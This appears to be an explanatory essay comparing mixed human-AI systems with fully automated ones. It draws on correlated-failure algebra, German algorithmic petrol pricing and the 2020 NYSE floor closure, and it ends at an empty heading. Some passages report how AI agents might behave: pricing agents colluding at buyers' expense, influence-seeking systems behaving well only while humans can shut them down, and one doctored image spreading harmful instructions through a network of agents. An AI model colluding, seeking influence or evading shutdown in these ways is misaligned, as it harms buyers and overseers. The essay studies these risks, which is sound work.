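# Mixed human and AI populations versus fully automated ones: which is safer?

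## The choice and the arguments on each side

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. They now trade shares, set prices, drive taxis and write software, and in most of these fields people still do some of the same work. For example, human drivers share junctions with driverless cars, and human traders buy from algorithms. Owners and regulators can keep this mix or automate all of the work. Their decision depends largely on cost and speed, but it also affects safety, and people who disagree about it often have different dangers in mind. Those who favour full automation tend to look at how often a single driver, trader or clerk makes a mistake, while those who want people to stay worry more about rare failures across the whole system at once.

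### Who acts and who supervises

A *mixed population* is a system in which people and AI agents (or simpler programs) both act and affect each other. In a *fully automated population*, every acting member is a machine, even if people own or supervise the machines. An all-human population is the baseline. The *automation share* is the fraction of members that are machines, from 0 in an all-human population to 1 in a fully automated one. A road with one driverless car in a thousand and a road with one human driver in a thousand are both mixed, though they may differ in most other ways.

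A *mixed-model group* is a fully automated population built from different AI models, with no people in it. It is an alternative to human participation as a protection against shared faults.

People can act in a system, for example by driving, trading or diagnosing patients, or they can supervise machines that do so. A taxi fleet without drivers is fully automated even if dozens of staff watch it from a control room. When a fault stops the driverless cars, human drivers on the same road keep driving without having to notice that anything is wrong. A supervisor has to notice the fault, understand it and intervene, and a fault shared by many cars creates all of that work at once. If 100 cars stop together and one supervisor needs ten minutes for each, the last car waits almost 17 hours. In faster systems, a supervisor may have no time to intervene. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) warn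 in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups in which people and machines interact, that people may react too slowly to correct machines' errors before these grow into a crash.

*Correlated failure* means that many members fail at the same time more often than they would if they failed independently. It usually has a *common cause*, a single fault, input or event that makes many members fail at once, such as a bad software update. A *monoculture* is a population whose members share the same model, data or software, and therefore its weaknesses. *Adversarial exploitation* means deliberately seeking out and using a weakness of some members. *Fallback capacity* is the ability of some members to keep a system running, or to restart it, when the others fail.

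### The case for keeping people

The argument for a mixed population has four premises:

1. Machines of one kind err alike.
2. People err differently from the machines.
3. Enough people remain to matter.
4. The people who remain keep their skill.

The argument for keeping people in the population as insurance against AI failure depends on four conditions. The AIs must tend to make the same mistakes, since otherwise there would be little to insure against. People must not share those mistakes, or they would fail along with the AIs. There must also be enough people left to keep things running, and they must still know how to do the job.

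The best-known statement of the first premise is in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They argue that developers build most AI agents on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, and that few companies can afford to train one at the frontier. Many agents therefore run on a few models and share the same blind spots, biases and security holes. Different companies' models may also resemble each other, because their training data overlap and developers train new models partly on the output of old ones.

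Faults can also spread from one AI agent to another. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2024) on simulated networks of up to a million agents, where one doctored image was enough to start an infection. Each compromised agent passed the harmful instructions on in ordinary exchanges, and the number of steps needed to take over the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if every compromised agent compromises one more at each step, twenty steps are enough to reach a million agents.

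High-frequency trading is an older example, in which algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second. These algorithms react in similar ways to the same public information, and Tsvetkova and colleagues report that their actions correlate more than those of human traders. This usually makes prices more accurate, but it occasionally sets off a cascade. The 2010 Flash Crash, the robotaxi fleets that stopped together, and the experiments with identical language-model agents, which tend to behave alike, all test how far the premise holds.

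Hammond and colleagues recommend a remedy for monoculture that involves no people: diversify the agents and their underlying models, watch for correlated behaviour, and release updates gradually. They add in a footnote that new developers had begun to build state-of-the-art models more cheaply, which would reduce the concentration their argument starts from. Their report therefore supports the worry that machines will make the same errors, but not the conclusion that people should stay. Whether a group of different models is a good substitute for keeping people depends on how independently the models fail, which researchers have measured in medical diagnosis.

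On the second premise, Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies the safety-engineering principle that a backup protects a system only if it fails for different reasons than the part it backs up. People miss hazards because their attention fades over a shift, because they overlook things while concentrating on one task, and because months without an accident make bad habits seem normal. A language model does not tire, and its mistakes have other causes. The designers of a laboratory-safety test had called current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that if a model that spots 70% is paired with a person who spots 80%, both miss the same hazard only 20% × 30% = 6% of the time. With an exhausted person who spots half, the figure is 15%, still far below the 50% that person would miss alone.

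Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the errors are independent. If they correlate at 0.3, the joint miss rate rises from 6% to about 11.5%. If the model misses everything the person misses, the joint rate is 20% and the model adds nothing. Radpour concedes this and says the most likely cause of correlated errors is people deferring to the machine and adopting its mistakes. Working alongside AI may therefore erode the difference that makes people useful, which is a reason to ask whether people in a mixed population act on their own judgement or on a machine's advice. Go programs that lose to a trick no amateur would fall for are an extreme example of how human and machine errors can differ. Doctors working with AI models are an example of what happens when one sees the other's answer.

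Wikipedia's experience modestly supports the third premise. When its anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, went down unexpectedly, the site still caught up with the vandals, though more slowly than usual. Tsvetkova and colleagues credit the variety of the remaining defences, which included other scripts, people using semi-automatic tools and people editing by hand in a browser. Few businesses would pay for that much overlap. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous agents to outcompete systems with people in the loop, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the same pressure on any firm that insists on close human oversight. The New York Stock Exchange's loss of its floor traders in 2020 provides a natural experiment on whether keeping a few humans matters, because an outside event changed one group and left a similar one unchanged for comparison.

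Skill is harder to observe than headcount. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people for a task and students stop learning it once it looks likely to be automated, even if machines cannot yet do it well. People's ability to take over can then shrink for years while the number of employees barely changes. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how AI catastrophes might unfold, describes the end of this decline, when people can no longer take over at all. The Flash Crash and the stopped robotaxis are relevant here because in both cases a halted system had to restart.

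### The case for full automation

The argument that fully automated populations are safer has three premises: each machine makes fewer errors than a person, machines gain from coordinating with each other, and a system without people avoids friction between people and machines.

The simplest of these arguments, and in many settings the most important, is that a fully automated population would make fewer errors per member. Where harms add up one by one, as road injuries largely do, the expected harm depends on the expected number of failures, which correlation does not change. The problems Radpour lists with tired and inattentive people are as much a reason to replace them as to back them up. A population with a lower average error rate does less harm on most days, so a defender of mixed populations has to show that the days when many members fail together are bad enough to outweigh this.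 The comparison of doctors, AI models and the two together tests the error rates directly.

A *coordination gain* is an improvement that comes from members being able to predict or communicate with each other, beyond what each does better alone. For example, cars that can predict when the car ahead will brake can follow it more closely. In a comment under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai suggests a much larger gain. AI systems could adopt a common goal and become copies of one another, so that a company or a whole economy run by them would avoid the coordination costs that limit human organisations. Dai presented this as a danger. A country that banned such mergers for safety would fall behind one that allowed them.

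Two things complicate the premise. First, members may gain at someone else's expense, as in *tacit collusion*, where sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. German petrol stations are the test case. Second, the easiest way to make machines predictable to each other is to give them the same software, but this also gives them the same faults, so improving coordination can create a monoculture. The traffic studies examine how much of the coordination gain remains when the machines differ or some human drivers stay on the road.

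Friction between people and machines is well documented, though in particular settings. Tsvetkova and colleagues report an experiment on a cooperative group-formation game in which mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots. The bots, trained on human behaviour, processed information less efficiently and adapted more slowly. Other experiments in the review found that people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine and exploit it more readily. Programs can also exploit people. Those that bid in the last moments of an online auction work mainly by taking advantage of amateurs who raise their offers in small steps. In the Überlingen air collision, human and machine instructions conflicted with lives at stake.

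However, removing the people does not always remove the friction. The same review mentions driverless vehicles that fail to interact properly with each other and cause jams because they learned from human driving. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that engineers should train machines separately for dealing with people and for dealing with machines. They also conclude that regulators should govern the "ecological diversity" of humans and machines, because similar information, speeds, algorithms and objectives can produce catastrophes such as flash crashes.

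Diversity alone does not deliver the benefit. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) call complementarity between human and machine abilities "an empirical achievement" that depends on how an organisation arranges tasks, incentives and responsibility. They write that the same closeness between humans and machines can also produce exploitation, correlated errors or weaker cooperation. Yasseri also co-wrote the 2024 review, so this seems to be a qualification from someone on the same side of the argument. The qualification is fair, because a regulator who only counted the kinds of members could approve a system in which everyone copies the same machine.

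### What happens when failures are shared

Some algebra shows where the two cases really collide. Suppose each of *n* members fails with probability *p*, and the failures of any two members have correlation *r*. At *r* = 0 one member's failure carries no information about another's; at *r* = 1 they always fail together. On average a share *p* of the members fails, whatever *r* is. The variance of the failing share, which measures how widely it swings around that average, is

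**p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n**

The formula comes from averaging *n* yes-or-no failures. Each failure contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the sum of these terms by *n*² gives the formula.

If *r* is zero, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which approaches zero as the group grows. If *r* is above zero, the variance stays above *rp*(1 − *p*) however large *n* becomes. With *p* = 1% and *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 4.3 percentage points for 10 members, 3.3 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, and it cannot fall below 3.1. A group with that correlation is therefore never steadier than ten independent members, whatever its size.

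Groups with the same correlation can have very different worst outcomes. A correlation of 0.1 fits a group that collapses completely about once in a thousand occasions and otherwise loses only scattered members. It also fits a group that loses about 11% of its members on roughly one occasion in eleven and never comes near collapse. Telling these groups apart requires knowing the common cause, which is a reason to study actual breakdowns as well as error statistics.

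In the extreme case, 100 identical agents fail together with probability 1%. The expected number of failures is 1, but the actual number is always 0 or 100. Replacing 20 of the agents with people who each fail independently 5% of the time raises the expected number of failures to 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.8. The system is now 80% worse by that average, but when the remaining 80 agents fail, about 19 of the 20 people are still working.

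Whether that is a good trade depends on how many working members the system needs. The table gives the chance that the system has too few.

| Working members needed | 100 identical machines | 80 machines and 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | below one in a billion |
| 15 | 1% | 0.0003% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.64% |
| 50 | 1% | 1% |
| 95 | 1% | 1.03% |
| 99 | 1% | 27% |
| 100 | 1% | 65% |

A service that can get through an emergency with 15 of its 100 members becomes far safer with people among them. One that needs half its members gains nothing, because 20 people are too few to keep it running, and they add everyday errors. A chain in which every member must succeed becomes far less safe with people in it. Much of the disagreement about mixed populations may arise because each side has different rows of this table in mind.

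Under the mixed-model remedy, suppose the 20 replacements are machines of an unrelated model that also fail together 1% of the time. Expected failures stay at 1, and a system that needs up to 20 members falls short only when both models fail, which is 0.01% of the time. This is more reliable than using 20 people if the system needs 20 members, but less reliable if it needs 15, because people fail one by one. With five unrelated models of 20 agents each, a system that needs 50 members falls short about once in 100,000 occasions, which replacing 20 machines with people cannot achieve. These figures assume that the models fail independently, which would not hold if they shared a cloud provider or training data.

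The example's assumptions about people are just as idealised. People suddenly carrying the whole load might fail more often. If each has a 50% chance of failing on the day the machines go down, the system that needs 15 members is back at a 0.98% chance of falling short, which removes nearly all the benefit. The example also assumes that one person does as much work as one machine. If each machine does the work of ten people, the 19 surviving people deliver about 2% of normal output.

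### When people could not take over again

The formula treats *r* as a fixed property of the machines, but in Christiano's scenario it changes with people's fallback capacity. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that perform well in training. A strategy aimed at gaining influence for the system itself would also perform well, since good performance is a way to gain influence. Systems with such a strategy would behave usefully as long as people could shut them down and manage without them. Christiano writes that people eventually reach the point where "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", and the systems then no longer have an incentive to behave.

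A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might trigger the breakdown. A few systems would go wrong, the disturbance would push others outside the conditions they were trained for, and frightened people would make mistakes. After this breakdown, unlike an ordinary one, the influence-seeking systems would still be there and would be too capable to remove. On this account, the ability to do without machines would be valuable even if nobody ever used it, because it keeps good behaviour worthwhile for the machines. Christiano thinks that preserving this ability would take a large deliberate effort and might be very expensive. Catching every small failure early could make people less willing to pay for it, because they may never see a medium-sized accident.

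Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, doubted that the world would stay in this in-between state. He argued that fairly well-aligned AI (AI that does what people intend) would immediately help people align the rest and undo earlier damage, while if people had already lost the power to reverse things, the slide would continue to near-total loss of control. Either way, there would be no long period in which the outcome depended on people's ability to manage without AI. In the same exchange, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. These replies weaken the story about influence-seeking machines, but they do less to weaken its more mundane half. A faulty update can stop a whole fleet of machines even if no machine seeks influence, and a society that has forgotten how to work without the fleet would still be stuck.

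Kulveit and colleagues argue that full automation is dangerous even if nothing breaks down. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People openly steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these institutions cannot function without human work and thought. Wages make up about 60% of United States output, and consumer spending, which people finance largely from wages, makes up about 70%. Even brutal regimes have depended on people and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic needs. Once machines do the work, institutions no longer need people, and this also weakens people's ability to steer them. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens content.

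This argument differs from the one about fallback capacity and sets a harder test for a mixed population. Twenty people in reserve may be able to rescue a system in an emergency, but they have bargaining power only if the system also depends on their work in ordinary times. A law requiring a human employee in every automated office would satisfy the definition of a mixed population but do nothing to address the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise.

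The main reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson argues that if AI systems are aligned, their income goes to their human owners, and people can also tax and invest. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either assume misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, and guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those. Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could even be better, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This reply does not fully settle the choice between mixed and automated populations, because Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence while a small group of owners keeps its own. For most people, that is close to the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe.

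*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people would organise, resist and fight over the technology, perhaps well before it arrives, and that the decline would change course or reverse. That makes a smooth decline less likely. But strikes and boycotts work because institutions depend on people, and automation removes that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as soon as employers can use machines instead. Resistance therefore has its best chance while people still do much of the work.

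## German petrol stations priced by people, by software and by both

German petrol stations allow a nearly direct comparison of all-human, mixed and fully automated markets. Software that sets petrol prices by machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017. By the end of 2018, neither station used it in some competing pairs, one did in others, and both did in the rest. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that in markets of two or three stations, profit margins rose only if every station adopted the software. One seller without it seemed to be enough to keep prices from rising. This result favours keeping some people in a market, but laboratory experiments with human and automated sellers suggest the opposite.

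Since August 2013, German stations have had to report price changes to a federal transparency office, and apps and websites pass the prices on to drivers. The government wanted fiercer competition, but the data also let stations watch their rivals' prices unusually closely. People had already found ways to soften competition before pricing software arrived. In 2015 Shell promised holders of its loyalty card the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. A rival that cuts its price then wins few of Shell's customers, and economists who studied the promise found that average petrol prices rose quickly.

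### Working out which stations used the software

No public record shows which stations bought pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred it from the prices. A 2021 draft of their paper used price records from 16,027 stations, covering January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the average change was, and how long the station took to respond to a rival. For each measure, they used a statistical test to compare the periods before and after every possible week, and picked the week with the sharpest break.

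A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three behaviours showed a break within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations (3,323) met this test, more than half of them in the spring and summer of 2017. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54.

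Classifying individual stations is still guesswork. A trade magazine reported that software from the Danish firm a2i Systems had been on sale in Germany since that summer, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. The price data cannot show how much each owner left to the program, though one supplier estimates that 80–90% of owners do not interfere with its default operation. A station that shows no break may still use an older, simpler pricing tool, so "priced by people" here means "without signs of the new software".

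Before they adopted the software, adopters were in denser areas and faced more competition than other stations, and they may have had better managers. A plain comparison of margins would mix these differences with the effect of the software. The researchers therefore used adoption by the station's brand as an instrument, meaning a factor that makes a station more likely to adopt but affects its margins in no other way. Brand headquarters can subsidise equipment and training, which makes adoption cheaper for a station regardless of local conditions. Brands did not announce their decisions, so the researchers used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A rise of ten percentage points in that share raised a station's own chance of adopting by about 6.5 points.

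The result depends heavily on the instrument, because without it the estimated effect of the software on margins is negligible. The instrument would give a misleading estimate if brands that bought software changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time. Margins should then also have risen at stations with no competitor in their postcode. The estimated rise is 0.3 cents a litre at those stations and 0.9 cents at stations with competitors, which is reassuring. But the first estimate is uncertain by about one cent either way, so the two effects could be the same size.

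### Margins with no, one or two adopters

The most direct test uses about 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations. Neither station adopted pricing software in 780 of them, only one did in 390, and both eventually did in about 100. The finding about fully automated markets is therefore based on a fairly small group.

A station's margin is the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price. It averaged 8.4 cents a litre in markets where neither station had adopted pricing software. The table shows the estimated change in margin relative to those markets, in cents a litre, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the 2021 draft.

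| Time since adoption | One station adopted | Both stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period | −0.8 (−2.4 to 0.8) | +3.2 (0.8 to 5.6) |
| First six months | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | +0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
| Seven to twelve months | +0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | +1.2 (0.0 to 2.4) |
| More than a year | −0.1 (−0.7 to 0.5) | +3.9 (0.4 to 7.4) |

Margins rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, with two adopters but did not change measurably with only one. Most of the increase came after about a year. The whole-period estimate for a single adopter is too imprecise to prove much, since it is consistent with anything from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of 9%, but the estimates by time since adoption are much more precise. Assad and colleagues also checked whether a fall in the rival's margin could have offset a rise in the adopter's, and found no significant change in the rival's margin.

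The reported size of the increase has changed over time. Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper gave 28%. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, put it at "almost 40 percent" in a summary of the accepted version. A year later, the Marketing Science Institute's notice for a talk by Ershov gave 30% for markets with two or three stations. The published article's abstract gives no percentage.

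The 2020 paper used prices for E10, a petrol with 10% ethanol, while the 2021 draft used the more popular E5. The accepted version added markets with three stations. It also stopped using the size of price changes as a sign of adoption and started using reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather. The researchers say that the choice of fuel makes little difference, and no single change clearly explains the gap between the estimates. The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in any one version, since the confidence interval around the 38% runs from about 10% to 66%. "Roughly 30 to 40%" is a fair summary as long as nobody relies on the exact number.

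Hammond and colleagues use the case as evidence that AI systems can collude, and report the 28% as the effect of adoption in two-station markets. They do not mention that the effect required both stations to adopt, the detail that matters most for comparing mixed populations with fully automated ones.

How the stations changed their prices is better evidence on whether they colluded than their higher margins, which could also come from software that predicts demand better. Where both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one followed the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, and by 23 points after the first year. Stations did not become quicker to follow a rival's price increase. In markets without the software, the usually more expensive station undercut its rival on about three days a month. Where both stations used it, the estimated frequency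 was indistinguishable from zero.

Two other explanations fit less well. If the programs were bad at competing, margins should have started high and fallen as the programs improved, but they rose. Economists Brown and MacKay have shown that a seller with faster software can push prices up without collusion, because its slower rival knows the faster seller will react. Their model predicts the largest effect where the two sellers' technology differs most. Those are the markets where only one seller adopted the software, and margins there did not change.

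### How a program learns that undercutting does not pay

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that software can reach collusive prices by itself. In its simulations, pricing programs that learned by trial and error competed against each other over a very large number of rounds. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and after a while both returned to high prices.

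A small example shows why this can happen. Two stations sell 100 litres a round between them, and each can take a high margin of 10 cents a litre or a low one of 6 cents. They split the sales equally if they charge the same price; otherwise the cheaper one sells everything. The table gives a station's profit in one round.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges high | €5 | €0 |
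| Station charges low | €6 | €3 |

In a single round, the low price earns more whatever the rival does, so two sellers who consider only that round both end up with €3. A learning program of the kind Calvano and colleagues used also takes later rounds into account. It keeps a table that estimates all future profit from each price it could charge, given the two prices in the last round. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of the best choice in the next round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

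Learning can then go as follows:

1. Both programs start by choosing mostly at random. Low prices earn more on average, so both drift towards them.
2. Random trials occasionally put both at the high price in the same round. Each earns €5 instead of €3, and the number for staying high after a round of high prices goes up.
3. One program tries a cut and earns €6. The other has already learned that staying high against a cheaper rival earns nothing, so it charges low in the next round, and both earn €3.
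4. The bad round that follows a cut pulls down the number for cutting. Once it is lower than the number for staying high, the program stops cutting except in its random trials.

Suppose a euro in the next round is worth 95 cents now. Keeping the price high forever is then worth €5 ÷ 0.05 = €100. Cutting it once, suffering one round of low prices and then returning to high prices is worth slightly less, at €6 + 0.95 × €3 + 0.95² × €100 = €99.10. If the rival never reacted, the program could undercut forever, which would be worth €6 ÷ 0.05 = €120, so high prices are stable only because the rival reacts.

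This path is possible but not inevitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that an algorithm's design affects how far prices rise above the competitive level. Miklós-Thal and Tucker showed that better predictions of demand can also give sellers new reasons to undercut a shared high price. Nobody outside the suppliers knows whether the German programs learn in this way. The published description of a2i's software looks closer to a simpler type, which predicts from past data without trying out prices at random. In theory, such programs cannot learn to collude if they only choose the best price for the present moment.

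Fast responses may be enough to discourage price cuts, even without such learning. If the rival in the example matches a cut halfway through the round, the station that cut earns €3 in the first half and €1.50 in the second. Its total of €4.50 is less than the €5 it would have made by doing nothing, so no later punishment is needed. The cut pays only if the rival takes more than two-thirds of the round to respond. German petrol prices are public and software can react to them within minutes, so a station has little time to profit from being cheaper.

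The delay of about a year is consistent with trial-and-error learning. In the simulations, profits barely changed for the first 500,000 rounds, which Calvano and colleagues estimated would take at least a year in a real market. But human cartels can be just as slow. The vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise their prices, and petrol retailers in Australia also went through a long adjustment. The delay is therefore consistent with collusion in general and doesn't identify machine learning as the cause.

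### Does one human seller protect buyers?

The German results seem to support the rule that prices stay competitive as long as one seller in the market is a person. The two-seller example suggests a possible reason. A program can quickly match a human rival's price cuts, but the human may take hours to match the program's. Cutting its price is therefore still profitable for the program, which keeps the market competitive.

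On this reading, buyers benefit because the human seller is slow, so a slow machine would protect them just as well. A human owner who checked the rival's price every few minutes would offer less protection, and one who had learned over several years that the rival matches every cut might stop cutting. The data end in December 2018, too early to show whether this happened. People also collude with each other, as court cases against petrol retailers have shown.

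Laboratory markets are a useful check because they remove most of the difference in speed between people and programs. Everyone sets a price once a round, so a person can answer a program's price cut in the next round. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2023), Normann and Sternberg compared groups of human sellers with groups in which a program replaced one of them. The program followed a version of tit-for-tat, copying its rivals' behaviour. With three sellers, prices were significantly higher when one was a program, even though the other two were people. The firm with the program earned less than its human rivals, who benefited from the higher prices. With four sellers, the program made no significant difference to prices.

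Tobias Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2021) tested self-learning programs against people in the same market. With two sellers, prices tended to rise with the number of programs. With three, programs weakened competition only if most of the sellers were programs and the people were inexperienced. Tsvetkova and colleagues, including Werner, summarise the experiments as showing that algorithms are often more collusive than people in small markets and also foster collusion when mixed with people.

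So the presence of a human seller does not reliably prevent high prices. Normann and Sternberg's program was built to reward cooperation, which German pricing software may not be, and students in a laboratory have less at stake than a station owner. But the experiments show that people will join in high prices if a machine makes this safe and profitable. The number of sellers and the kind of program they face seem to matter at least as much as whether one of the sellers is a person.

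It is also unclear whether different programs would compete harder than identical ones. Two stations with the same supplier may have the same software, and a supplier that receives data from both could coordinate their prices even if neither owner asked it to. In the United States, tenants and other plaintiffs brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023, claiming that its rent-setting software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. Clark and Ershov point out that nobody knows which programs the German stations use, and they recommend a census. If margins rose only where both stations had the same program, using different programs could protect buyers as a human seller appears to. If margins also rose where the programs differed, mixing programs would protect buyers no better than using the same one everywhere. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude have also matched each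 other's prices, so using language models does not by itself remove the problem.

If speed makes price cuts unprofitable, a regulator might try to slow sellers down. Germany did this for price increases only, limiting stations to one a day, at midday, from 1 April 2026. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026), a study by ZEW and the University of Düsseldorf's DICE institute, compared margins at about 15,000 stations before and after the change, over a 28-day window centred on that date. Petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre, which is more than the estimated effect of two stations adopting the software. There was no significant effect for diesel.

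The increase was largest immediately after the reform and then faded. The study is a before-and-after comparison over a short period, and DICE reports that the conflict in Iran was also affecting fuel prices, so the reform may not have caused all of the increase. But such a rule could plausibly backfire. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon can't raise it again until the next midday, which makes cutting more expensive. All stations also know exactly when their rivals can raise prices. Slowing price increases does not slow the response to a rival's price cut, which was the part of the software's behaviour that protected high margins.

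### What high prices say about safety

High petrol prices are only a partial stand-in for a safety failure. Where both stations adopted pricing software, drivers paid about 4 cents more a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. The loss was small for each of many drivers, and they could have recovered the money if prices had fallen again. No station stopped working, and the case doesn't show whether people could take over if the programs failed together. The programs may even have done what their owners wanted, since suppliers advertised that their software could avoid price wars.

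The case is still worrying because separate programs, each working for its own owner, appear to have settled into an arrangement that benefits the owners at buyers' expense. They could have done so without being told to, and any station that cuts its price faces retaliation. The same pattern would be more dangerous if people relied on AI agents to check each other's work, because an agent that reported another's mistakes might also face retaliation. The petrol data do not show that this would happen, but they make it harder to assume that machines with separate owners will keep each other in check.

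In *Algorithmic Collusion A Real Problem for Competition Policy* (2020), a policy article from the same year as their simulations, Calvano and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness was still hard to assess. Competition law offers little help in the meantime, because in most countries it targets agreements and communication between sellers, and a firm that merely installs pricing software has neither agreed nor communicated with its rivals.

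Automation has one advantage for regulators, which is that a program's pricing rules are in its code rather than in someone's head. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run programs through simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish a rival's price cut to keep prices high. A fully automated market might then be easier to police than a human one. The tests would have to run for a long time, though, because in Germany a program tested during its first six months alongside another program would probably have passed.

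## The New York Stock Exchange without its floor traders in 2020

In the German petrol markets, a human seller seemed to protect buyers mainly by being slow. Floor traders at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) are also slower than the algorithms around them, but their defenders say they contribute information. The exchange closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19, but electronic trading continued. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used the closure to measure the floor's contribution. Trading cost more and prices were less accurate without it.

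### What people still did there

The NYSE is the only one of 13 registered US stock exchanges that still uses floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023), an announcement of the study. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), a briefing for the US Congress, put electronic trading at about 80% of the NYSE's volume just before the pandemic. The number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 to a few hundred over a few decades.

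Floor brokers trade for clients such as investment funds. Staff of the designated market makers, firms that must keep trading orderly in their assigned stocks, also worked on the floor. These firms trade mostly by algorithm, but their staff could run an opening or closing auction by hand if it looked difficult. People mattered most in these auctions. *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*, a podcast from the trade association SIFMA, estimates that floor brokers handled about 5% of trading during the day but 33% of the auctions.

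The closing auction sets a stock's official price for the day, which index funds use to value their holdings. Investors send in orders to buy or sell, and at 4 pm the exchange matches them at a single price. If investors want to sell a million shares at the current price but buy only 600,000, there is an imbalance of 400,000, and the price has to fall until supply meets demand. The exchange publishes the imbalance and a provisional price during the last 15 minutes so that other investors can send offsetting orders.

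*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) describes a privilege that floor brokers had in the closing auction. Ordinary orders had to arrive by 3:50 pm unless they reduced an imbalance, but a floor broker could enter, change or cancel a "D-Order" (discretionary order) until ten seconds before the close. The published figures excluded D-Orders until 3:55, though they made up about a third of the auction.

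When the floor closed, D-Orders disappeared and floor brokers could no longer execute trades. Market makers worked remotely and ran nearly all auctions electronically. The exchange had never traded with its floor closed before. Earlier closures, such as those after the 9/11 attacks and during Hurricane Sandy, had stopped all trading. People at banks and funds still decided what to buy and sell, so the closure removed only one group of people from the market.

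### Separating the closure from the pandemic

The exchange's own researchers compared trading in the month before the closure with the three and a half weeks after it, and found that trading became more expensive. But share prices crashed in the first period and rebounded in the second, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the closure from the effect of these price swings.

Brogaard and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. They compared stocks listed on the NYSE with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. Suppose the cost of a trade rises from 10 to 15 cents on the NYSE and from 10 to 14 cents on Nasdaq. The method attributes 4 cents of the NYSE increase to the pandemic and the remaining cent to the closure. The two groups can start at different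 levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount if the floor had stayed open.

The first measure was the spread, the cost of trading immediately instead of waiting for a better price. If the best bid for a share is $49.99 and the lowest asking price is $50.01, anyone who buys a share and immediately resells it loses 2 cents. Rearick reports in *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE* that NYSE spreads widened by 11% relative to the controls. In the example, that would raise the loss to about 2.2 cents a share, so someone who bought and resold 10,000 shares, worth half a million dollars, would pay about $22 more. Roesch told Rearick that the cost falls mainly on investors who trade often or in large amounts.

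Pricing errors grew by 2–6%. These are temporary gaps between a share's market price and an estimate of its value given all available information. A stock that typically strayed 10 cents from its estimated value would then stray 10.2 to 10.6 cents.

The quality of auctions also fell, according to Roesch. One measure of quality is the jump from prices just before the auction to the closing price. A large jump suggests that the auction matched buyers with sellers poorly. In Hu and Murphy's data, the average jump grew by about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq, or 2 cents on a $50 share.

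These effects are modest, but a few hundred people produced them in a market where algorithms did most of the trading. The damage was greatest in the opening auction, the half hour after it and the closing auction, according to passages from an early version of the study in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* Brogaard and colleagues argued that trading is least routine at those times and therefore hardest to automate. The timing also makes the floor a more likely cause, since a general difference between NYSE and Nasdaq companies should have affected the whole day. This evidence is not conclusive, because traders also react to overnight news at the opening, and there was a lot of it in March 2020.

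### Two partial reopenings

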